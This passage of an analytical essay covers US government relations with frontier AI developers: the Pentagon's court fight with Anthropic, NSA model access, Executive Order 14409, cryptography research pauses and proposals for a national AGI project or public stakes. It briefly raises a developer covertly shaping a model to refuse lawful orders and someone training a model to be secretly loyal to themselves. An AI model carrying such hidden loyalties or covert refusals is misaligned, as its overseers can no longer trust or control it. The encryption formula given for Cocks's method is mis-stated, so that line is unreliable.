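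The government's supporters argue that elected leaders and their officials, rather than suppliers, should decide how the armed forces operate. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, said a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Those who filed for Anthropic included Industry Trade Associations (2026).

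Anthropic replies that some lawful uses are still dangerous. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei held out because the company's products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. That position doesn't stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, but doing so is awkward if the military already depends on Claude, as US forces apparently did in Iran.

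### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different legal powers. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked parts of the government's action on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

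Judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) left the Pentagon's designation in force while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

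Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. This fear has a technical basis, because developers train models to refuse certain requests and no customer can read the weights and list everything a model will refuse. The Pentagon could keep a fixed copy on its own servers, where Anthropic couldn't change it, but that copy would be well behind the frontier within months.

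However, the same reasoning applies to every closed model. A company can sign a contract that allows any lawful use and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful orders, whether by design or by accident. The fear, taken seriously, is a reason for the military to control model weights itself or test models much more thoroughly, rather than to distrust one company.

The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it may not punish them for unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant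 the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

Nine months after the designation, Anthropic still had the world's highest-scoring model, so losing the Pentagon as a customer evidently doesn't force a developer out of the frontier. It is unknown whether a literal ban on contractors would have done so, because Judge Lin intervened within weeks.

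### Who may use Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, belongs to the department that declared Anthropic a risk. But Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cites a New York Times report that the agency has exceptions to the restrictions and is experimenting with versions of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful cyber model. According to current and former officials, the agency tests the defences of US military networks and evaluates how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

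The exception weakens the claim that Anthropic's models are too risky for the department to use at all, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that commanders shouldn't depend on Claude in combat. An NSA analyst whose model refuses a request can try another the next day, while a commander may have no time to switch during an operation.

Even favoured agencies have had unreliable access. During the export-control dispute of June 2026, parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's order. The loss resulted from a failure of coordination within the US government, not from a company denying it technology, and the government had the power to restore the model and did so.

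Access to Mythos also varied outside government. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Anthropic first shared a preview version with 150 organisations important to cyber defence, hoping they would fix flaws before attackers found them. Those organisations could protect themselves sooner than others. Limited release therefore concentrates the use of a capability even when the number of companies able to build it stays the same.

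### Does buying from several companies preserve competition?

A national security directive issued in June required defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. According to Defense One, it also encouraged them to buy from a diverse group of suppliers to avoid depending on one company. The Pentagon had already faced the risk of such dependence in February, when it fell out with a supplier whose model it was using in a war.

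Having several suppliers protects the buyer. The Pentagon could hardly have removed Claude if it had depended on Claude alone. The July 2025 contracts had equal ceilings for four suppliers, which gives an HHI of 2,500. Removing Anthropic raises the HHI to 3,333, which is more concentrated but still leaves the Pentagon three companies to choose from.

It is less clear that buying from several suppliers preserves competition among developers. Dividing the same small budget among more companies gives each of them less. A buyer that can easily replace any supplier can also demand the same terms from all of them. If every contract must permit any lawful use, companies can compete on price and ability but not on the limits they set, so a government might meet no more resistance from ten suppliers than from one.

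All four companies are also American. Buying from several of them keeps military AI from becoming concentrated in one company, but does not affect its concentration in one state.

Agencies would do more for competition if they made it easy to switch models, for example by requiring common interfaces and keeping their own test results. They could also reserve some contracts for companies behind the frontier. A model six months behind might be good enough for translating documents or planning maintenance, and a reliable customer could help its developer survive. Small companies with specialised models would probably benefit most, since these contracts are small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

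### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Government testing of American models began with a civilian office, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It has published detailed results for several models, including the Chinese ones whose lag it measured.

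Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shifted this work towards the intelligence agencies. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting officials including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

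The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

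Whether the order covers a model depends on the model's cyber ability. A model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at attacking computers. The order is equally concerned with defence, and directed CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That should spread the use of advanced models, though not the ability to make them.

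One clause rules out using the framework as a basis for mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but it restricts only what officials can do under that section of the order. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that is free to release a model can therefore still lose most of the world as a market.

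### Objections to a secret test

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that developers can decline to join the framework but can't decline to be labelled, according to Breaking Defense. Developers can't see the benchmark, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order also says it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer would need other legal grounds to challenge its label.

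There are good reasons to keep some of the test secret. As with CAISI's private tests, developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, and attackers can't use the questions to learn which methods the NSA considers most dangerous. But CAISI publishes its scores and describes its methods, whereas a classified benchmark could favour one company's models without outsiders noticing. The government could let cleared experts from several developers, or an independent body, check the test without publishing it.

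The order itself attaches no penalty to the label, but the label would matter if other departments used it to decide which models companies could export or the government would buy. A covered model might then lose foreign customers, or gain military ones who took the label as proof of quality.

### How much a 30-day wait matters

An earlier draft included a request for access 90 days in advance. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

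The difference between a 30-day and a 90-day wait is large compared with the lags measured in 2026. If the best open-weight model is three months behind and its developer releases it immediately, an American model that waits 90 days will reach customers at about the same time as an equally good rival. With a 30-day wait, it would keep two months of its lead. The American company would still have the better model in its own laboratory during the wait, so the delay would hurt its sales more than its research.

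These figures probably exaggerate the loss. Developers need time to test models anyway, and the government's 30 days can overlap with their own tests. A later release also means rivals start distilling the model later, which would delay some of their releases too. Testing on this scale is unlikely to change the number of frontier developers much. A longer or less predictable wait would matter more, especially to a small company with one product and little cash.

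In August the White House decided to leave open-weight models out of the programme. This spares their developers the wait, which slightly favours publishing weights, but it also exempts the models for which early testing would be most useful. British and American testers published their findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 a week after its release, when anyone could already have downloaded the weights. A voluntary American programme could do little about Chinese releases, but it could have included American open-weight models.

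### "All the models"

The NSA wants more than a preview of the most dangerous systems. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event in August, adding that the agency would use that access. He didn't name any companies, and it wasn't clear whether developers had begun submitting models under the June order.

Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the developer's own service, as any customer does. It might run a copy in a government data centre, which the developer would find much harder to withdraw. Or it might receive access only to test the security of classified networks. Running a copy in a government data centre would give the agency the most independence, but would also create another place from which a spy could steal the weights.

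If the NSA saw every developer's models before release, it would have knowledge that no company has. Anthropic doesn't know how good OpenAI's next model is, but the NSA might know how good both companies' next models are. This would concentrate knowledge in a state without reducing the number of companies. It could also help the government respond to a dangerous lead, because officials would no longer have to infer who was ahead from release dates. Developers have to trust that nothing the agency learns from one of them reaches another.

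### CIA briefings on China

Agencies now also share information with developers. On 8 December 2026, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI with American companies, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). One current and two former officials confirmed the story, and a former official said that the CIA had created a new unit to do this. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the recipients, but the Post couldn't confirm which companies took part or how detailed the briefings were.

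American spy agencies had long refused to collect foreign companies' secrets for the benefit of particular American firms. Officials thought intelligence agencies existed to protect the nation, and giving stolen trade secrets to chosen companies would distort the domestic market. President Obama banned such collection in 2014, and President Biden repeated the principle in a 2022 order. The CIA wouldn't say how its briefings fit with Biden's order.

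Sharing intelligence with companies may be compatible with the American rule against giving them competitors' secrets. Telling a company that China is short of a certain chip, or that Chinese spies are after a certain method, is different from handing it a competitor's code. The CIA has studied other countries' technological progress for decades, and during the Cold War it passed stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors. Pressure to relax the rule had also been growing, because former senior officials have long argued that Chinese spies take American technology and pass it to Chinese companies.

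How much the briefings help depends on their content. Suppose a developer has enough chips to test 100 ideas a week and learns that ten of its planned ideas have already failed in a Chinese laboratory. It can skip those ten and finish its list about 11% faster. Real gains are probably smaller, because Chinese developers are behind on most tasks and publish many of their methods. Warnings about spies may be more useful to a leading American developer than any information about the research of rivals that are behind it.

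Government briefings of this kind favour large American developers over everyone else. A start-up or university that doesn't receive them has to repeat the failed experiments and may not learn that spies are targeting it. This would do little to reduce the number of frontier developers today, since all the obvious candidates seem to be on the list, but it could matter more for a newcomer.

### Protection that also restricts

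On the same day, the NSA said it was working with AI companies because foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" their models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It added that the collaboration lets companies develop technology "at full speed with confidence". This protection makes copying harder, so it should keep the number of capable developers worldwide lower and make it safer for American companies to spend heavily on research that a rival might otherwise steal.

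Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Anthropic had reportedly been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The NSA denied slowing technology, but DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency didn't say whether it had asked for the pauses.

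Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and military communications, so an intelligence agency would greatly value a general method for breaking it. Constantin (2026) writes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Axios reported the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed. Lotz reports that the agency feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break codes itself.

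The NSA is considering going further, with rules that might require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, limit commercial users' searches for flaws, and give the NSA a first look at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports the same proposals and the agency's denial.

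Some of the restrictions have industry support. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they were limiting customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when", and called encryption a special case. It is a special case partly because disclosing a weakness lets everyone replace the weak method, while an agency that keeps it secret can read other people's messages until somebody else finds it.

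Requiring clearances would considerably reduce the number of organisations able to do advanced code-breaking with AI, because the US government generally grants clearances only to citizens, while AI companies recruit from all over the world. Large companies could set up separate cleared teams, but this would be much harder for a start-up or a university department. A first look would put the NSA ahead of all the organisations that remained.

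The rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers or people who run open-weight models. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in the 2026 tests. If Anthropic paused from October until May, a follower seven months behind would by then have a model as good as those Anthropic was selling when it stopped. Anthropic's unreleased models were presumably better, so the pause might protect its most advanced findings for longer, but it can't protect them indefinitely unless followers also stop improving.

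### What agencies build for themselves

There is no public evidence that an intelligence agency or armed force has trained a frontier model from scratch. The known cases are mostly adaptations of models built by others, or models built for one kind of work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the military's leading research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model for military intelligence. The researchers further trained the model, which they called ChatBIT, on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large model.

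The Guardian and two Israeli partners reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been building a language model from large quantities of intercepted Arabic conversations. No company could buy this data. Ordinary language models learn mainly from written text, much of it formal, so private phone calls could make a model much better at understanding spoken dialects, even if it remained weak at science or programming.

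American agencies seem to rely more on companies. In 2023 the CIA was preparing its own chatbot for searching public information, and in 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an offline computing system for US intelligence agencies. Calling such systems "agency-built" can be misleading, because the agency may have built the interface, search tool and security around a model it could not have trained itself.

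An agency that adapts an open-weight model gains independence, though it doesn't increase the number of frontier developers. Neither Meta nor the US government could withdraw Llama from the Chinese researchers who adapted it. Adaptation therefore spreads capability among states, but at a level some months behind the best models. The lag will be longer if an agency is still using a model it adapted years ago.

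A state could train a frontier model in secret, but it would be difficult. Suppliers and electricity companies would notice the chips and power that training requires, and satellite images would probably show the site. The state could hide the purpose of the computing more easily than its existence, for instance by renting part of a company's data centre. It would also need researchers whom companies pay extremely well, although patriotism, legal pressure or access to unusual data might persuade some of them to join.

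The NSA's behaviour is some evidence that the US government doesn't secretly have a better model than industry. An agency with a much better model would have less reason to test Mythos or ask for every commercial model. This isn't conclusive, because such an agency would still want to know what everyone else could do and might hide its own abilities by acting like an ordinary customer. But the White House's instruction to obtain the best models from industry suggests that officials believe industry has them.

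### GCHQ's hidden discovery

Intelligence agencies have been far ahead of outsiders before. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by sending a courier. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle this wasn't necessary. A recipient could publish a key for encrypting messages and keep secret the information needed to decrypt them. This became known as public-key cryptography.

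Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. To encrypt a number m, the sender calculates

c = mⁿ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and the number 4 becomes 31. Someone who knows the two primes can work out that raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves 4 again. Anyone can factor 33, but factoring the product of two primes hundreds of digits long was far beyond the computers of the time.

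GCHQ kept the work secret and made little practical use of it. Researchers outside the agency soon made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976. They also published a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public, which Malcolm Williamson had found at GCHQ in 1974. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a more general version of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ revealed its part only in 1997.

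| Discovery | First found in secret | Found by outsiders | Hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970, GCHQ | 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption using two primes | 1973, GCHQ | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | 1974, GCHQ | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, IBM | 1990 | 16 years |

The last row is the closest precedent for the pauses of 2026. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking a cipher by comparing how it encrypts slightly different messages. IBM's researchers knew about it when they designed a standard American cipher, and the company kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this in 1994, after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had rediscovered the method. IBM and the NSA had kept their lead for 16 years, so the GCHQ case alone would give too low an estimate of how long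 secrecy can last. The list may still be misleading, because outsiders cannot count the secrets they have not matched.

The comparison with AI models fails in several ways. Cocks said he found his method in about half an hour, and anyone with enough mathematical skill could have done the same. Someone with the right idea for a frontier model would still need the chips. That need makes a hidden lead in AI harder for a small group to match, but also harder to hide. Rivals can also distil any model that a developer sells, whereas outsiders couldn't learn GCHQ's method by using a product.

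A head start also matters more in AI, because a hidden model that did research could help to design the next one. Discovering public-key cryptography didn't make GCHQ's mathematicians better at discovering other things. If AI capability doubled every six months, a four-year lead like Cocks's would make the leader 256 times as capable as the follower.

The old comparison fits code-breaking results that AI models discover better. Such a result may fit on a few pages, and others who learn that it exists will know where to look. To get people to replace an important protocol, the NSA had to reveal publicly that it was weak, as it did in its December warning. In the 1990s, Washington tried to control the use and export of strong encryption but ultimately failed, according to Reuters. Any lead the NSA gained from seeing a result first would probably be shorter than IBM's, since rivals can now put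 thousands of copies of a capable model to work on the same problem.

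## National and multinational projects

Armed forces and intelligence agencies depend on a few companies for their best models, and some writers think governments should organise frontier development themselves. A government could merge the existing developers into one project, which would leave fewer of them, or pay for a new developer, which would add one. It could also buy shares in the existing companies without changing the number of developers. These proposals mainly concern companies and states, but a merger would also affect AI systems, because most of a country's best chips and researchers would be devoted to one family of models.

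### The case for a single American project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for merging the leading AI companies. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build superintelligence. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

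His main argument is that once Chinese intelligence makes stealing model weights its top priority, no private company will be able to protect them without government vetting of staff, constant monitoring and physical defence of data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly already penetrated every leading American developer. This claim goes well beyond the public record, which contains no theft of a frontier model's weights.

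When several developers have equally good models, a thief needs to break into only one of them, so merging them into a single project could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose three such developers each have a 20% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer's weights are stolen is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. For a single project with the same security, the chance would be 20%.

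Aschenbrenner also objects to chief executives commanding what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He thinks one of them might be able to overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders more than a company's board. He adds that competing companies may be unable to pause for three months to make a dangerous model safe, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety.

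In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The details were more modest than the name suggests. The commission proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. The companies would have more money and equipment but could remain separate competitors.

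Government involvement has grown about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, with the NSA testing models and the CIA briefing developers, but no companies have merged. He allowed for a looser arrangement, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so his forecast could come true without reducing competition much. The stronger version, in which companies merge and researchers work at a guarded site, could still come true by 2028, but there was little sign of it at the end of 2026.

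### What a merger might cost

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the same proposal and reaches a tentative verdict against it. One of its main questions is whether a merger would lengthen America's lead over China. The calculation used earlier for chip controls gives a rough idea. If three equal developers pooled their chips, their best model could have three times as much training compute. With effective compute growing elevenfold a year, this would lengthen the lead once, by

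ln 3 / ln 11 ≈ 0.46 years

or about five and a half months. That is a large gain when the whole lag is three to seven months. But China could cancel it by merging its own developers, and Forethought expects that an American merger would prompt China to speed up. A large government project might also be slower to make decisions and less inventive. If it took 15 months to make the progress its rivals made in 12, it would lose the extra lead in a little over two years.

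A longer lead might not make the project more careful either. If Congress had paid for it to beat China, stopping near the end would be politically difficult. Competition at home would certainly fall, though teams inside the project might still race one another. Some useful competition would also disappear, since companies now look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals. Regulation could reduce harmful competition without a merger.

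The security argument is also weaker because a merged project would be a more valuable target, and Forethought thinks it might attract earlier and more serious attacks. In the example of the three developers, the benefit disappears if the extra attention raises the merged project's risk of theft from 20% to 49%. A successful theft would also do more damage, because the thief would get all three companies' methods. The government could instead protect the companies separately, as it has begun to do.

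Forethought's strongest objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Companies with close rivals have to sell good models to the public soon after building them, whereas a single project could keep its best model for itself. Few people outside the project would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, such as someone training the model to be secretly loyal to themselves. The project would also be much closer to the president than several companies could be.

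Aschenbrenner and Forethought both fear a coup, but they disagree about whether the institutions that restrain the armed forces could also restrain an organisation whose AI was far better than anything available to Congress or the courts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports each view. The courts did restrain the government, with a judge blocking some of its measures within weeks. But the dispute arose because Anthropic, as an independent company, could refuse the Pentagon's terms, and refusing would have been much harder for a project inside the government.

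Rules could limit a merged project's power. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. A narrower project would do only the pre-training and leave the rest to competing businesses. Forethought warns that such rules would be less reliable than real competition, because a government that made them could also repeal them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI research accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, a singleton in Bostrom's sense, controlled by whoever controlled the project.

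### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb began slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. A British report concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and Aschenbrenner notes that the American committee at first ignored it. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, and the first test took place in July 1945.

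The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test. American intelligence had thought 1953 more likely. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had obtained the American plutonium design, and the Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The stolen design shortened the work, but Soviet engineers still had to do most of it themselves, including finding uranium, building a reactor and producing the plutonium.

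From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, but it still couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs. The United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet nuclear programme, though historians can argue over whether it could have, and the monopoly did not lead to a singleton.

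| | Atomic bomb, 1942 to 1949 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The US government | Mostly private companies |
| Who uses it | The US armed forces | Businesses, governments and the public |
| What a spy can steal | Designs | Methods, or the weights of a finished model |
| Hardest thing to reproduce | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Runner-up's lag | 49 months | 3 to 7 months |

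Private companies are already paying for AI development, which removes one of the main reasons for a government project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of one year's American output at the time, and no company would have spent that on a weapon with a single customer. In 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion, more than 2% of American output. The government could still offer security, electricity and legal authority, but it doesn't need to persuade anyone to invest.

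AI is also harder to keep secret because companies sell it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that AGI may be less like a bomb than like "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools and knowledge. Most military technologies are like this, and a government can keep a weapon secret without controlling the whole industry that supplies its parts. The essay also discusses which step in AGI development a rival couldn't reproduce. Chips are the best candidate, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far fewer chips.

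The four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests are a poor guide to how long a secret AI project would stay ahead, because theft could end its lead sooner. Even with a complete bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has a finished model and can run it on chips they already own.

The B-29 bomber is also a precedent, from the Second World War, for developing a strategic weapon without merging companies. Aschenbrenner points out that it cost more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing developed the bomber in partnership with the military, and later used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

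### Government shares in AI companies

In June 2026 American politicians began to seriously discuss public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of them, and Altman met him soon afterwards, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026). President Trump then confirmed that his officials were considering ways to give Americans a share. He said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Altman had been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year.

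Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake* describes the two main proposals. OpenAI suggested a 5% government stake, while a Sanders bill would have a fund acquire 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that would cost $340 billion a year, or 4.9% of the fund's value. OpenAI and Anthropic were still spending more than they earned, so early dividends would have to come from profitable companies or share sales.

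The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had itself offered the US government a 5% stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases the $42.6 billion value on OpenAI's March funding round. That is about $125 per American, which would pay each person $6 a year at the same rate of return. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

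By October the talks had produced no decision. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports an interview in which Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. Asked about buying shares, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He had in mind the government's profitable stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. But the government acquired that stake by converting grants under an existing law, and a similar deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

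Even a small stake would create a conflict of interest. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's offer days after the company had restricted a new model at the administration's request. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would lose money by delaying the company's models and gain by delaying a competitor's. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* adds that a government shareholder would have a reason to rescue a failing company with public money. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the favouritism between them but would still disadvantage a start-up without a government shareholder.

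Sanders's plan would affect competition differently, because a fund that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would gain little when one took customers from the other. It would therefore have less reason than an ordinary shareholder to want them to compete, and with half the votes in each company, it could limit competition between them. Counting companies would not show this concentration, since they might remain legally separate, with several families of models, even if one owner coordinated them.

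*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few extremely rich people shouldn't control it. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both full nationalisation and government stakes. It argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical methods to support, and that competition is better at finding out which ones work. It favours broad taxes to spread the gains and general regulation to deal with the dangers.

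Ackerman is right that company ownership gives a few people great power over everyone else, but nationalisation would move much of that power to the president. Two months earlier, a federal judge had found that the administration illegally punished Anthropic for its opinions. A tax would share the money without giving the government any new control over the models, so it fits Sanders's economic aim better than Ackerman's. For people who mainly want democratic control, a law that applied equally to all developers would carry less risk of favouritism than shares.

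### How China directs companies it doesn't own

China's government influences its AI developers with far less formal ownership than Sanders proposes. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. A small investment with special rights can therefore give a government more influence than a larger one without them. The effect of OpenAI's proposed 5% share on control would depend on the votes and board seats that came with it.

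The Chinese government also sets goals and lets companies compete to meet them. In 2017 it announced that China should lead the world in AI by 2030. The science ministry then assigned companies different specialities, such as self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba and medical imaging for Tencent. All three later built general language models anyway. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and local governments have subsidised computing and electricity. Because this support helps many companies, it probably keeps more developers in business than the market alone would.

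The Chinese state restricts what AI companies may release and influences which chips they buy. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their models. Officials have also pressed companies to use Chinese chips, to reduce dependence on American suppliers. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips after officials encouraged it to, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The attempt slowed DeepSeek, one of China's best developers.

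None of this requires a merger, and competition among DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others has served Beijing well. The government could still decide to merge them. In 2015 it merged the country's two largest train makers into CRRC, partly to stop them from undercutting each other abroad. Merging the AI companies would be harder because they are private and have foreign investors and rival founders, whereas the state already owned both train makers. But the government already licenses the AI companies' models, influences their chip purchases and finances many of their suppliers, so it would have many ways to persuade them, especially if Washington merged its own developers first.

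### Countries that want their own models

Most governments have no frontier developers to merge, so they are trying to create one. Their projects are often called sovereign AI, a term used both for training a model from scratch and for adapting one that somebody else has trained. Adapting produces a useful model at a much lower cost, but the country may have to wait for a foreign developer to release a better one, whereas training from scratch teaches it how to make the next model.

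South Korea has drawn the strictest line between domestic models and those that reuse foreign components. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million) and regular contests to eliminate the weaker teams. The ministry wanted the models to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped two teams. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had reused part of Alibaba's Qwen model to process images. LG, which led the first round, said its model ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index.

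That is a real achievement for a small budget, but the model isn't a frontier model. The entire programme had less money than the estimated $480 million cost of training xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4. The 95% target is also a weak measure of capability, because the same model could reach it on an easy benchmark and miss it badly on a hard one. South Korea's October 2025 agreement with Nvidia may be more important. It covers more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for government-backed computing and most of the rest for Korean companies.

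The United Arab Emirates has both trained models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. In 2023 a state research institute in Abu Dhabi trained and released Falcon 180B, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. It was among the best open-weight models at the time but was behind GPT-4. Two years later a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The university has since trained its own base model for K2.

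The UAE's largest investment is in computing. G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts could run about 140,000 H100s, more than thirty times the number of chips used to train Falcon. The centre will be one of the world's largest, but the UAE will not fully control what runs there, because OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle will operate it and the chips need American export licences.

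The European Union is also starting with computing. In 2025 it planned five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips. *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports a newer plan for seven, costing about €30 billion. At 100,000 chips each, the seven would have 700,000 in total, about 12% of the number Nvidia will make in 2026. A gigafactory can rent its chips to many users, so the total overstates what any one European developer could use for training.

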